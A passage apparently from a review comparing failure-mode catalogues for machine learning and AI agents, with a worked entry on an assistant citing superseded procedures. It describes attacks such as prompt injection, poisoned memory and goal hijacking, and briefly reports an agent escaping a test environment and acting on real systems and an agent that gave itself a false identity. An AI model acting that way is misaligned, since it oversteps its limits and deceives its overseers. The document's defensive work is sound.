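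"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" lists 11 intentional failures, which are caused by attackers, and 6 unintentional ones. Three of the attacks work through the model's input, by altering a query, placing a deceptive object in the physical world, or making the model do a task it was not built for. Four tamper with the training data, the model or the surrounding software. The other four extract private data or copy the model.

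The six accidents are reward hacking, side effects, distribution shift, natural adversarial examples, common corruption and incomplete testing. A side effect is damage that an agent does on the way to its goal, as when a cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase. Natural adversarial examples are unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong. Common corruption covers fog, noise, tilting and similar changes to an image.

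Every entry has a short definition and at least one example or a link to examples. The attack entries also list which of confidentiality, integrity or availability the attack damages, and four of the 11 indicate whether the attacker needs inside knowledge of the model. The original version adds a comment on whether the attacker misuses the system in the traditional sense. For tampering with a shared model, the comment includes legal questions, such as whether the site that hosts the model has a duty to check it and whether a developer who unknowingly used it is liable.

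The accident entries have none of this. The column for the type of damage says "Safety of the system" in all six rows, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The selection is also narrow. Reward hacking and side effects, as defined, apply only to systems trained by reinforcement learning, and the list has no entry for miscalibration or shortcut learning.

Some of the attack fields are unreliable too. Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as an assurance that only authorised people can modify the system, but they classify an altered query as an attack on integrity, although the attacker modifies only the query. Spring and colleagues suggest that machine learning failures may not fit well into the three traditional categories and may justify a finer scheme.

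The entry on physical objects also wrongly describes a 3D-printed rifle that a classifier took for a turtle, whereas Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. The difference matters to an engineer designing a test from the entry, because a missed weapon and a false alarm need different responses. The copy that Microsoft maintains still contains the mistake.

The catalogue prescribes no defences, on the grounds that the right defence depends on the system and its likely attackers. It refers engineers to two companion documents. One is a guide to threat modelling, in which a team works through a design and asks who might attack it and how. The other is a "bug bar", which rates each type of vulnerability, for example as critical or important, so that incident responders know what to deal with first. Microsoft reports that it changed its development process across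 the company to include both, but it does not report fewer failures as a result.

The document probably stayed current longer because it left out defences. But its two companions are security tools, so they help much less with accidental failures. They offer a threat model and a severity rating to an engineer worried about poisoned data, while one worried about distribution shift gets only the document's definition and an example of a simulated agent that learned to avoid lava and failed when researchers moved the lava slightly.

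### Two criticisms

In December 2019 somebody posted the catalogue to a mailing list for safety engineers. Pai (2019) replied in *Failure Modes in ML* that many of the entries seemed to be failures of a machine learning component, while others were failures of its development process, which could cause the component to fail. Pai asked whether it was common to combine the two.

The clearest case is "incomplete testing", which happens before release and can't be observed in a running system. It may explain why a model later fails on unfamiliar inputs, but so may many other things. The entry on natural adversarial examples has a related problem. It attributes the failure to "hard negative mining", but researchers use that method to find inputs a model gets wrong, and it doesn't cause the errors.

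The catalogue can reasonably include incomplete testing, since engineers have long analysed processes as well as products. Manufacturers use a version of FMEA that lists how each production step could go wrong, and incomplete testing is a failure mode of the testing step. However, the 2019 document does not record what each entry applies to, so it does not help practitioners decide when to check for it. Someone monitoring the bank's fraud detector can watch for a shift in its inputs, but incomplete testing should be discussed in a review before release.

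Spring and colleagues argued that the 11 attacks are best understood as candidates for the Common Weakness Enumeration, which lists general types of flaw, and not as individual vulnerabilities of the kind that receive CVE identifiers. At the time, the enumeration had one entry on attacks against machine learning. It matched one of the 11, the altered query, which suggested that at least ten more entries were needed.

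This is a mild criticism, because a failure mode is by definition a class, but it does show what the catalogue cannot do. Scanning software typically works out which version of a product an organisation runs and looks up the identifiers attached to it. US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, which in practice usually means those with a CVE identifier. The bank cannot use an entry called "model stealing" to check whether the particular model it bought is affected, and the entry does not oblige anyone to fix anything.

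The comparison also shows a weakness in naming an entry after the attack, since a name that describes the missing defence gives the engineer something to inspect. The enumeration's existing item describes a recognition system with "Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations", while the 2019 catalogue calls the same thing a "perturbation attack". The bank cannot prevent a thief from altering the details of a payment, but it can find out whether its detector checks for altered details.

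### Microsoft's lists for agents

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, published a catalogue of failure modes in AI agents in April 2025. According to Microsoft, the team started with failures it had found in the company's agents, asked other Microsoft groups to check the list, and then interviewed outside developers.

The catalogue separates security failures, which damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society, for example when a system serves some users worse than others without being instructed to. It also labels each failure as novel, meaning that it occurs only in agents, or existing. Fabricated answers are an existing failure, but they can do more damage when an agent acts on them.

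Unlike the 2019 document, this one describes the effects of failures and suggests controls. Developers can guard against poisoned memory, in which an agent stores a malicious instruction and later follows it, by requiring outside approval for each new memory, limiting which components can access the memory, and restricting the format of what it holds. The suggestions don't depend on any particular technology, so a team still has to work out how to build them into its own system.

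In June 2026 the team added seven categories, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes:

- compromised suppliers, where a third-party tool or template carries hidden instructions
- goal hijacking, where instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal
- trust escalation between agents, where a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that another agent does not check
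- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen
- contamination of a session, where material introduced early biases later steps
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools
- disclosure of the agent's tools or internal design, which makes later attacks easier

Microsoft says it updated its 2025 list because agents that operate screens had moved from research into production, software for the Model Context Protocol had accumulated 99 CVE identifiers during 2025, and its red team had spent a year attacking deployed agents. The 2025 list had been largely a forecast, and the year's results confirmed some of its predictions, contradicted others and revealed failures it had not included.

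That makes the newer list better grounded, but it is hard to judge by how much, because the announcement ranks failures with phrases such as "very high frequency" and doesn't give the number of attempts. Some categories also overlap. A tool with hidden instructions in its description could count as a compromised supplier or plugin abuse, so two teams might file the same incident differently.

All seven additions concern attacks because the evidence came from a year of red teaming, which can show what an attacker can achieve but will seldom uncover an agent that fails unnoticed on an ordinary task. The false success messages and lost handoffs described in the previous section are good reason to think that accidents needed more entries as well.

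Microsoft calls the list "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It asks teams to consider, for each category, whether the failure can occur in their own system, under what conditions, and whether some control would detect or prevent it. But the same announcement calls four of the new categories "mandatory test classes" for any agent that touches production data or outside systems. A team can follow both instructions by testing for all four and then adding controls where the tests show a need.

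### A worksheet for the development process

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, catalogue failures in the making of a model. The method comes from Torc Robotics, a self-driving vehicle company, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification firm. It divides development into eleven steps:

1. request data
2. collect data
3. ingest data, which means importing it for storage or use
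4. validate data
5. preprocess data
6. train the model
7. tune the model
8. analyse the model
9. deploy the model
10. validate the model
11. analyse feedback from use

The paper describes 37 potential failures across these steps. For instance, if data arrives late, a vehicle's model may learn from the wrong season. A team that deploys a model without a way to return to the previous version may struggle to deal with a problem after release.

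A template presents this material as a worksheet, with the columns for the development step, failure mode, causes and current best practice already filled in. The team then completes the usual FMEA columns, including the effect on the wider system or customer, three ratings, a recommended action and the person responsible for it. Short guide words help people think of causes. For the preprocessing step, "missing" suggests poor handling of missing values, "incorrect" suggests mistakes in scaling the data, and "too little" suggests inadequate feature engineering (the work of turning raw data into useful inputs).

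This arrangement partly addresses Pai's point, because it treats development as a process and names the step at which each failure occurs. But the old confusion remains. The column headed "Potential Failure Mode of the ML Model of Interest" includes items such as insufficient preprocessing, which is a failure of a step, not of the model. The text also presents poor handling of missing values as a failure, while the template lists it as a cause.

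The filled-in columns could save a team a lot of time if it treats them as prompts. Some pairings of failure and remedy are weak. The suggested remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm is to optimise that algorithm's settings. The remedy for inadequate feature engineering is to document changes to the data, which would help someone find the mistake later but would not improve the features.

Schmitt and colleagues wrote the template partly to fill a gap in international standards. One technical report from the International Organization for Standardization mentions FMEA "at the process level" but gives little guidance on how to do it. Schmitt and colleagues had not yet published a worked example from a real project, but planned to. The method also does little to address attacks. The only security failure among the 37 failures it lists is a breach that exposes sensitive data while a team is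 importing it.

### A table organised by level

Pan and colleagues drew up their AI-FMEA table for the running system and placed failures at four levels. The lowest is a technical component, such as a model that makes a wrong prediction. The second is the operational loop, in which an agent might choose the wrong tool or retry without limit. The third is the agent's conduct, which covers actions outside its authority. The fourth is the network of agents and the people who govern it.

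The operational loop and conduct are easy to confuse. The operational loop concerns whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should have, while conduct concerns whether its actions stayed within what it was allowed to do. An agent could run every check correctly and still open a file it had no right to read.

The table lists twelve failure modes, from drift and miscalibration to information lost between agents. Each row gives the level, typical causes, detection signals and controls. The detection signals are its most useful addition. For drift, they include accuracy that decays while the inputs stay stable, which is what the bank would see when a gang starts testing stolen cards at the online game shop.

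The levels overlap in practice. At least half of the rows span two or three of them, and a severe incident can involve all four. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent in a cybersecurity test that finds a way out of the test environment, keeps acting after it should have stopped, and affects real systems. The incident also reveals poor oversight by the people running the test. An engineer could enter it in several places, but the levels still suggest a different repair for each part.

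The table also lacks a column for effects, even though FMEA stands for "failure mode and effects analysis", and it has no column for severity or the person responsible. Pan and colleagues discuss severity elsewhere in their paper, but someone who used the table alone could learn how to spot and block an unsafe action without learning how much harm to expect.

### NIST, ATLAS and OWASP

Three widely used security references start from what an attacker does. One is the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The latest final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), and NIST released a draft of the next edition, under the same title, on 9 November 2026 (Hamin, 2026). The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the life-cycle stage at which they happen, and the attacker's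 goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes mitigations and includes a glossary.

NIST mainly aims to establish a common language that other standards and practice guides can build on. This suits someone writing a company's security policy or comparing two research papers. It is less useful to an engineer who has an hour to decide what to test, because a hierarchy of attacks doesn't show which ones the engineer's system is likely to face.

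The research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base that grew out of work with Microsoft and 11 other organisations in 2020. ATLAS arranges attacks in a matrix of tactics (an attacker's aims at different stages) and techniques (ways to achieve those aims). MITRE intends it for security analysts and for people who develop or install AI systems, who can use it to assess threats and plan tests. Version 5.0.0 of its data, from autumn 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025).

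ATLAS has since grown quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 new mitigations and more than 20 new case studies from one phase of a joint project with companies including JPMorganChase, Siemens and Verizon. Some of these may already be included in the autumn 2025 totals. The project also prepared scripts that imitate a prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, so that defenders can practise.

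ATLAS also labels each technique by maturity, meaning how strong the evidence is that somebody can use or has used it. A technique labelled "feasible", for example, has worked in a research or academic setting. Engineers often ask whether published attacks happen outside a laboratory, and they can check these labels to find out. None of the other lists discussed here seems to have an equivalent.

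Another strength is that techniques are linked to mitigations, but the mitigations are broad. Version 5.0.0 had 26 mitigations for 112 techniques and sub-techniques. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) points out that the mitigations do not depend on any particular technology, so an auditor needs additional rules to connect each one to evidence. For example, if the mitigation is to limit the number of queries, somebody must decide which setting or log would prove that the bank does so.

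OWASP, a non-profit, is best known for its list of ten serious security risks to websites. Spring and colleagues describe that list as more pragmatic than the Common Weakness Enumeration because it aims to help web developers decide which protections to put in place first. OWASP now applies the same approach to AI. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses the 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten risks for language model applications and its list of 15 threats to agents. OWASP also has a top ten for agents, and an unsigned guide called *MITRE ATLAS* matches ATLAS to all ten categories in that list.

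The lists are short enough for a team to read in an afternoon, but as a result each category covers many different problems. As well as attacks, the language model list includes problems that don't require an attacker, such as misinformation and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power than it needs.

Researchers use such lists to describe what their tests cover. The study of kernel-level evidence tested whether records from the core of an operating system can reveal attacks on agents. Its tests included at least one attack from 11 of the 25 OWASP categories, partly covered three more, and left out the other 11. A category counted as represented if the tests included one attack from it. By that standard, a supplier could claim to cover all ten of OWASP's main risks after running only ten tests.

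### The catalogues compared

The table compares the six later catalogues. Where a catalogue omits something, a team would need a second source, but the omission is not necessarily a fault, since a list of attacks need not cover accidents.

| Catalogue | Main users | Organised by | Recorded for each entry | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agent taxonomy (2025, updated 2026) | Engineers, security and safety staff, risk managers | Safety or security; novel or existing | Description, effects, suggested controls | Systems other than agents; accidents among the 2026 additions |
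| ML FMEA (2025) | Development teams and safety assessors | Eleven development steps | Causes, effect, current practice, three ratings, action, owner | Most attacks; failures specific to agents |
| AI-FMEA (2026) | Reliability engineers | Four levels, from component to network | Level, causes, detection signals, controls | Effects, severity, owner |
| NIST taxonomy (2025; new draft 2026) | People who build, assess or govern AI, and authors of standards | Type of machine learning, life-cycle stage, attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | Definition of the attack, mitigations | Accidents |
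| MITRE ATLAS (monthly releases) | Security analysts and AI developers | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Description, maturity, linked mitigations and case studies | Accidents |
| OWASP lists (2025) | Developers of language model applications and agents | Short lists of major risks | Identifier, description, preventive measures | Less prominent risks; most accidents |

The differences are easier to see with a particular failure. Suppose the bank's engineer wants to prevent another loss like the one through phone-number payments. NIST and ATLAS offer nothing directly relevant, because the thief stole from a customer and did not attack the model. The 2019 document offers the name "distributional shifts" and the lava example. The ML FMEA is more helpful, because its first step includes the risk of requesting incomplete data and its last recommends monitoring for drift. The AI-FMEA adds signals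 to watch for and suggests routing doubtful cases conservatively, which at the bank might mean sending them to a reviewer.

Now suppose the bank introduces an assistant that reads customers' emails, and the engineer worries about prompt injection. The ML FMEA has no entry for it. The closest entry in the 2019 document describes an attacker who reprograms a model by sending it a crafted query directly, whereas here the instructions arrive in somebody else's email. The AI-FMEA mentions injected instructions in a row on hostile environments. Microsoft's agent taxonomy, ATLAS and OWASP cover the problem at greater length, and the engineer could design a test from ATLAS's case studies.

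No single catalogue would have served the bank well in both cases. A reasonable minimum for most teams is one worksheet that covers accidents and one current list of attacks. Teams that use agents should also look at the taxonomy of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues, since the worksheets barely cover miscommunication between agents.

### One list or two?

Using two lists creates its own problem, because an engineer usually sees a symptom before knowing its cause. If an agent acts on a false note in its memory, an attacker may have planted the note, or the agent may have written it by mistake. Pan and colleagues put poisoned and stale memories in the same row and name the same causes for both, such as a memory that never discards old notes or resolves contradictions. Many of the same controls would help with both. An engineer with only a list of attacks would look for an intruder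 and, after finding none, would have no other entry to check.

Microsoft defines two of its new categories in ways that exclude similar failures with no attacker. Session contamination requires an adversary who introduces misleading data early in a session, but in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents' own early mistakes misled them in much the same way and shaped everything afterwards. Trust escalation begins with a compromised agent that claims a false identity. This leaves out the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner", since no attacker was involved. Checking identities independently would help against false identities whether or not there is an attacker.

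There are also good reasons to keep attacks separate from accidents. An entry on an attack needs to record what the attacker must know and have access to, which doesn't apply to an accident. Engineers want to know whether anyone has carried out an attack, which ATLAS's maturity labels indicate, whereas for an accident they want to know how often it happens per use. Attacks also change as attackers adapt. Security teams already have their own identifiers, severity ratings and disclosure procedures, and a list like ATLAS fits easily into these.

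A joint list of accidents and attacks may also neglect one of them. The 2019 document gave accidents fewer fields and fewer entries, probably because its organisers were mostly concerned with security. The AI-FMEA avoids this by using the same columns for everything, but it omits the attacker's knowledge and access. A joint list could avoid both problems by using common columns for symptoms, effects and controls, and adding extra ones for attacks.

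The better choice seems to depend on the reader's job. A red team planning an exercise thinks in terms of an attacker's aims and will find ATLAS easier to use. The person on call when the bank's detector starts to miss payments needs a list arranged by what the system is doing wrong. As Evtimov and colleagues found, that person often cannot tell an attack from an unfamiliar but legitimate input. A joint list is therefore more useful for operations. Where an attacker could cause the same failure, its entry can cite the relevant ATLAS technique, so the security team does not have to copy that detail into a second list.

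## What should a catalogue entry contain?

An engineer who opens a catalogue usually needs to know whether a failure mode applies to their system, how to notice it and test for it, how much harm it could do, what to do about it, and who should do it. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, similarly recommend starting from users and their purposes. In their example, a buyer who wants processing power needs computers classified by things like memory and processor speed, while one who cares about everyday use needs them classified by how they interact with people.

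Nobody seems to have compared engineers using fuller entries with engineers using shorter ones, so the argument for including most fields is based on the problems that occur when they are missing.

### Does it apply to my system?

An entry needs a name and an identifier that stay the same when somebody rewrites or reorders the list. The 2019 catalogue by Siva Kumar and colleagues numbers its attacks from 1 to 11 and its accidents from 1 to 6, so "number 3" could mean either distribution shift or the recovery of private data from a model. One attack appears as "Reprogramming ML system" in the summary and "Reprogramming deep neural nets" in the detailed table. A team that used these labels in its incident reports would have trouble counting the incidents of each type later. The identifier should also carry no meaning, because one that includes a category becomes wrong when the entry moves to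 a different category.

The definition should state how the failure mode differs from the most similar one. Otherwise two engineers may file the same event in different places. Shah and colleagues had a similar problem when two annotators independently judged which software projects counted as agentic AI. Their agreement scored only 0.32 out of 1, then rose to 0.83 in a second round after they had discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria. Some of the gain may have come from the discussion itself. Shah and colleagues also added clearer boundaries and short examples to several definitions after piloting their survey on four people.

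An entry should also describe the systems and conditions in which the failure occurs. For example, "systems that answer questions using documents that people revise" lets an engineer quickly tell whether the entry applies to their system. "Language models" would be too broad, and a product name would soon go out of date.

The conditions that trigger a failure should have their own field because they can change what a team does. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes a method IBM developed for classifying software defects, which records what triggered a defect separately from its type. In records from IBM's MVS operating system, boundary conditions, such as values at the edge of an allowed range, were the most common trigger for a kind of memory corruption. Timing, which was commonly believed to be the main trigger, accounted for only 12.4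 per cent of cases. Inspecting the code for boundary conditions would therefore find more of these defects than testing it on a wider variety of hardware.

### How would I notice it and test for it?

Causes, mechanism and effects need separate fields, as a dispute over outages at Amazon illustrates. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let a user's error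 have a broader impact than it should have.

With separate fields, a team could record all of this without settling on a single cause. The outdated wiki was a condition, the tool's inference and the engineer's trust in it were the mechanism, and the disruption was the effect. The lack of a limit on the impact was a gap in the controls. Each of these suggests a different repair, and a form with only one field for the cause would encourage the team to choose only one repair.

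A detection signal should be something an engineer can observe, and the entry should say where to find it. Wu's study of a personal assistant showed how long a failure can last while every indicator is green. Pan and colleagues want an agent's log to link each task to the system's configuration, the information retrieved, the tools used and any human intervention. An entry can be more specific, for example by recommending that the log include the version of each document retrieved. Without the version, nobody can later check whether the document behind an answer was current.

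The test in a catalogue entry needs a pass criterion. If the entry reads only "test for outdated answers", one engineer might ask five questions and another 300, and both would record the test as done. The criterion should state how many trials to run, what counts as a failure and how many failures the team will accept. It should also stop a useless system from passing, since an assistant that refuses every question never gives an outdated answer.

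### How bad is it, and who does what?

Severity and exposure belong in separate fields because a team can know one without the other. The unit of exposure also matters because it affects how well a failure rate predicts future failures. Suppose a factory's assistant answers 2,000 questions a month, 100 of them about a step that has changed since an earlier version of the procedure. One outdated answer a month is 0.05 per cent of all answers, but 1 per cent of those that could fail in this way. If the number of questions about changed steps doubles while the total stays at 2,000, the second rate correctly predicts about two outdated answers a month, while the first still predicts one.

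A real example shows that the failure can happen outside a laboratory and helps readers recognise it. The example should include only what its source supports. One of Amazon's four incidents was a six-hour outage, but neither Roytburg nor Amazon says which of the four involved the wiki, so listing the outage as the effect of the bad advice would be a guess.

An entry should list the known limits of each control, or a team may install the control and stop worrying about the failure. For example, telling a model to use only current documents does little good if nothing in the text shows which ones are current. An entry should also name a role responsible for handling the failure, because a failure that crosses departments can easily end up with no owner. A role is better than a person's name, which goes out of date when the person changes jobs.

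The last two fields help readers decide how far to trust the rest. The strength of evidence might be "reasoned", "shown in a test", "reported in use" or "measured in use". These grades extend the idea behind ATLAS's maturity labels to accidents. The date and configuration last checked are necessary because, as Pan and colleagues argue, a test result applies only to the configuration tested.

A published catalogue's editors can fill in the definition, mechanism and test, but they do not know how often a particular factory uses its assistant or who looks after the documents. An entry therefore needs a general part that many organisations can share and a local part that each team completes.

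### A complete entry

The entry below covers the hypothetical maintenance assistant described by Pan and colleagues, which leads a technician to follow a superseded procedure. The factory and its local details are invented.

| Field | General part |
|---|---|
| Identifier and name | FM-0142, superseded document presented as current |
| Definition | The system answers from a document that a newer version has replaced, and presents the answer as current. The entry applies to the whole assistant, including its document store and search, and not to the model alone. |
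| Boundary | The instruction appears in an older version of a document. If it appears in no version, use the entry for fabricated instructions. |
| Systems and conditions | Systems that answer from documents people revise. The risk is highest just after a revision, or where old versions stay in the store. |
| Causes | Old versions remain searchable; passages carry no version status; the search index updates late. |
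| Mechanism | Old and new versions use almost the same words, so the search may rank the old one first. The model sees no sign that the document is out of date, and neither does the technician. |
| Effects | The technician sees an outdated instruction, then carries out the wrong repair. The end effect may be a damaged machine or an injury. |
| Detection signals | The version in the answer log differs from the one in the register of approved documents; answers carry no version number; technicians report instructions that do not match the machine. |
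| Test | Pick 300 revised procedures and ask about one changed step in each. Then hide the current versions and ask again. Pass if no answer in either round presents a replaced instruction as current, and at least 285 answers in the first round are correct. |
| Real example | An engineer at Amazon followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated wiki. The case is similar, but Amazon did not say whether a newer version of the page existed. |
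| Strength of evidence | Mechanism: reasoned. Occurrence: one similar incident reported in use. General frequency: unknown. |

| Field | Local part |
|---|---|
| Severity | Usually a repeated repair; at worst, an injury from pressurised equipment |
| Exposure | About 100 answers a month about steps that have changed |
| Controls and their limits | Check each document against the register before answering (fails if the register is wrong). Show the version number and date (works only if technicians look). Require a second person to check safety-critical steps against the approved document (slow). |
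| Responsible role | The document controller owns the entry and keeps the register and index up to date. The assistant's engineer runs the test. The maintenance supervisor can withdraw the assistant. |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026, assistant version 4.2, document index of 30 November. Failed, with 2 outdated answers in the first round. |

Two failures in 300 is a rate of about 0.7 per cent, or roughly two outdated answers every three months at the factory's current exposure. The true rate could be higher, because the test rules out only rates above about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Such a rate may be tolerable for a door hinge but not for a pressure valve, so the supervisor might keep the assistant for minor repairs and require the second check for everything else.

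Writing out the controls also exposes a problem with deleting every old version, which is an obvious control. Some older machines may still need the old procedure, so "current" has to mean current for the machine in question.

Pan and colleagues advise limiting early use of AI systems in maintenance to tasks where a person confirms the output. In their example, the technician is in a good position to do this but has nothing to compare the answer with. The test above doesn't measure whether technicians notice outdated instructions, but a supervisor could measure this by adding a few to a training exercise without warning and counting how many technicians object.

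### The same failure filed as "hallucination"

A hurried author might have written this instead:

> **Hallucination.** The AI sometimes makes things up or gives wrong information. The severity is high. Mitigations are to use a better model, add citations and have a person review its output.

Most people would recognise the description, but it does not help the factory decide anything. It applies to every language model, so it gives an engineer no reason to inspect the document store.

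The label "hallucination" also points to the wrong signals. Pan and colleagues list missing citations and contradictions with sources, but here the assistant can cite a real, outdated document and report it accurately. A check for contradictions would flag the error only if the assistant had also retrieved the current version. A typical hallucination test, which looks for invented facts or references, would probably miss the error because the assistant invented nothing.

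The bad entry's severity rating does not distinguish a wrong answer about a pressure valve from one about the canteen's opening hours. Its remedies may not help either, because a better model may follow the outdated procedure even more faithfully, a citation may make technicians trust it more, and there is already a human in the loop. The entry names nobody as responsible, and its wording suggests that the problem belongs to the model's supplier, so the document controller, who could fix it, may never hear about it.

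The label also makes it harder to tell whether a repair worked. Suppose the factory records 40 "hallucinations" a year, 10 of them from superseded documents. If the controller fixes the document store completely, the total falls to 30, but it could also have fallen because the model improved or people reported less. With separate entries, the count for superseded documents would fall from 10 to zero.

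The catalogue should keep the word as a search term, because many people will type it when an assistant gives them a wrong answer.

### What makes a good category?

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy *T* as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible values:

*T* = {*D*ᵢ, *i* = 1, …, *n* | *D*ᵢ = {*C*ᵢⱼ, *j* = 1, …, *k*ᵢ; *k*ᵢ ≥ 2}}

Here *D*ᵢ is a dimension, such as whether an attacker took part, and *C*ᵢⱼ is one of its values, such as "yes", "no" or "unknown". Every object must have exactly one value on each dimension, so the values cannot overlap or leave gaps. Pan and colleagues use four levels that overlap, so the levels don't meet this condition, though the paper doesn't claim that they do. Causes don't meet it either, because one failure can have several. A catalogue probably needs to require a single value only where a team counts things or assigns work. An incident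 can then have one main failure mode and links to as many causes as the evidence supports.

Nickerson and colleagues also want a taxonomy to be concise, robust (detailed enough to tell objects apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory, though they acknowledge that conciseness and robustness can conflict. One of their optional checks is that every category contains at least one real object. This seems too strict for failures, since a plausible accident may deserve an entry before it hurts anyone. The field for strength of evidence shows which entries are still predictions.

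Nickerson and colleagues drew these criteria from argument and earlier literature, and demonstrated them by classifying mobile applications. They had good reason to want explicit criteria, because 30 of the 73 papers they surveyed that proposed taxonomies gave no method for building them. But they concede that a taxonomy can meet all the criteria and still not be useful, and the only general sign of usefulness they offer is that people use the taxonomy.

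Chillarege and colleagues offer the more practical advice of basing categories on what somebody has just done or seen. IBM's programmers chose a defect's type from the correction they had made. A defect corrected by changing a few lines that set a value was an "assignment" defect, while one that required a formal design change was a "function" defect. The researchers thought that asking programmers where a defect had entered the process would have been an opinion survey.

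The types were meant to apply to any product at any stage of development, so a team could track how the mix of types changed. In one component, function defects rose to almost half of the total during the last period of testing, which suggested that the component needed another design review instead of more testing. The researchers chose this component because they already knew its development had gone badly, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't really test it.

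In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) tested whether different people classify the same defects in the same way. They used defects from one project's code inspections and a scheme that IBM had applied. They found the classification generally repeatable, and also checked whether people confused some categories more than others. This is encouraging, but code defects are probably easier to classify than the behaviour of a trained model.

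Classifying failures by their correction also works less well for machine learning. Retraining may fix a shortcut, a shift in the data or a poisoned training set, so this method would group three quite different failures together. Some failures are never corrected. An entry can still classify a failure by something else that an engineer can observe. For example, an engineer can tell a superseded instruction from a fabricated one by searching the old documents for it, without a theory of what happened inside the model.

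A team can easily check its own categories by asking two colleagues to label the same twenty past incidents separately. Where their labels differ, the boundary between those categories probably needs rewriting.

### How should the catalogue be laid out?

The person on call needs to look up failures by symptom, but a designer about to change a document store needs to look them up by cause to see what the change might break. A catalogue therefore needs to index its entries by both symptom and cause.

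In the index of symptoms, each symptom should lead to several possible failure modes, with a check that separates them. For "a technician received a wrong instruction", it might look like this:

| Where the instruction appears | Likely failure mode | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| In no document | Fabricated instruction | Assistant's engineer |
| Only in a replaced version | Superseded document presented as current | Document controller |
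| In the current procedure for another machine | Wrong document retrieved | Assistant's engineer |
| In the current procedure for this machine | Error in the approved procedure | Procedure's author |

Some symptoms identify a cause much better than others. Shah and colleagues classified 12 kinds of symptom and 12 kinds of root cause separately from the faults, so they could look for pairs that often occurred together. Dependency drift caused nearly all the installation errors in their sample, so an index could send the reader straight to that cause. Strange behaviour by an agent had more varied causes, so the reader would need a list of possible causes.

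The worksheet by Schmitt and colleagues indexes failures by cause, listing them under the development step where they arise. This suits a team planning that step. But delays that leave a model with outdated training data appear under requesting, collecting and ingesting data, so an engineer who notices that a vehicle's model has learned from the wrong season would have to look in all three places. An index by symptom could list these delays together.

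A one-page summary should come before the indexes and give each important failure mode one line, with its identifier, a plain description, the main signal and the first action. Someone dealing with a live failure can use just this page. The full entries go after the indexes, for people designing tests or choosing controls.

The catalogue also needs a machine-readable form. For the superseded procedure, part of it might be:

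```yaml
id: FM-0142
name: Superseded document presented as current
search_terms: [hallucination, outdated answer, old procedure]
applies_if: [answers_from_documents, documents_are_revised]
retest_after: [index_update, model_change, prompt_change]
test: superseded_documents_300
owner_role: document_controller
last_checked: 2026-12-01
last_result: failed
```

With these fields, software can select the entries that apply to a new system, run the right test after an index update and attach the identifier to incident reports. The mechanism and the limits of controls can stay as ordinary text, because people have to judge them. The readable pages and the data should come from the same file, because otherwise somebody will eventually update only one of them.

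### How much is enough?

Long forms discourage people from filling them in, but filing an incident takes much less information than writing an entry. After roughly three hours of training, IBM's programmers classified each defect with about a dozen keystrokes, which took from under a minute to four minutes. Someone reporting an outdated instruction could similarly record the identifier, the configuration, what they saw and what happened as a result. Only the entry's author needs to spend an afternoon on the mechanism and the test.

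A sensible rule is to split an entry only when the two halves would need different signals, tests, controls or owners. Superseded and fabricated instructions differ in all four, so they need separate entries, but a superseded web page and a superseded PDF can share one. A rare but dangerous variant may also justify its own entry if a broad one would hide it. A few dozen entries seem manageable for readers. Shah and colleagues estimated that their survey, which asked practitioners to rate all 34 fault types, would take 10 to 15 minutes.

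The evidence is of limited use in deciding which fields to cut. It gives some support for written boundaries and for categories based on observation, and IBM's memory corruption case is a good argument for recording triggers separately. The case for pass criteria, responsible roles, limits on controls and two indexes is based on reasoning. Some of that reasoning is strong, since a test result can't be judged without a pass criterion, but it doesn't show that engineers with fuller entries prevent more failures.

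A team with little time could begin by filling in the name, boundary, conditions, main signal, test, first control and responsible role. It should leave the other fields visible but blank, so readers can see, for instance, that nobody has measured the exposure yet.

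## How should failure modes be ranked?

A team rarely has time to test for and control every failure mode that applies to its system. If the catalogue doesn't rank them, people will probably start with the ones that are easiest to fix or that somebody has just read about, and may leave a dangerous one unaddressed for months.

Software security has this problem on a much larger scale. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used gained only 1,363 entries in 2026, about 1.4 per cent of the number published. An organisation that fixed vulnerabilities in the order they appeared would fix roughly 70 for every one that attackers used.

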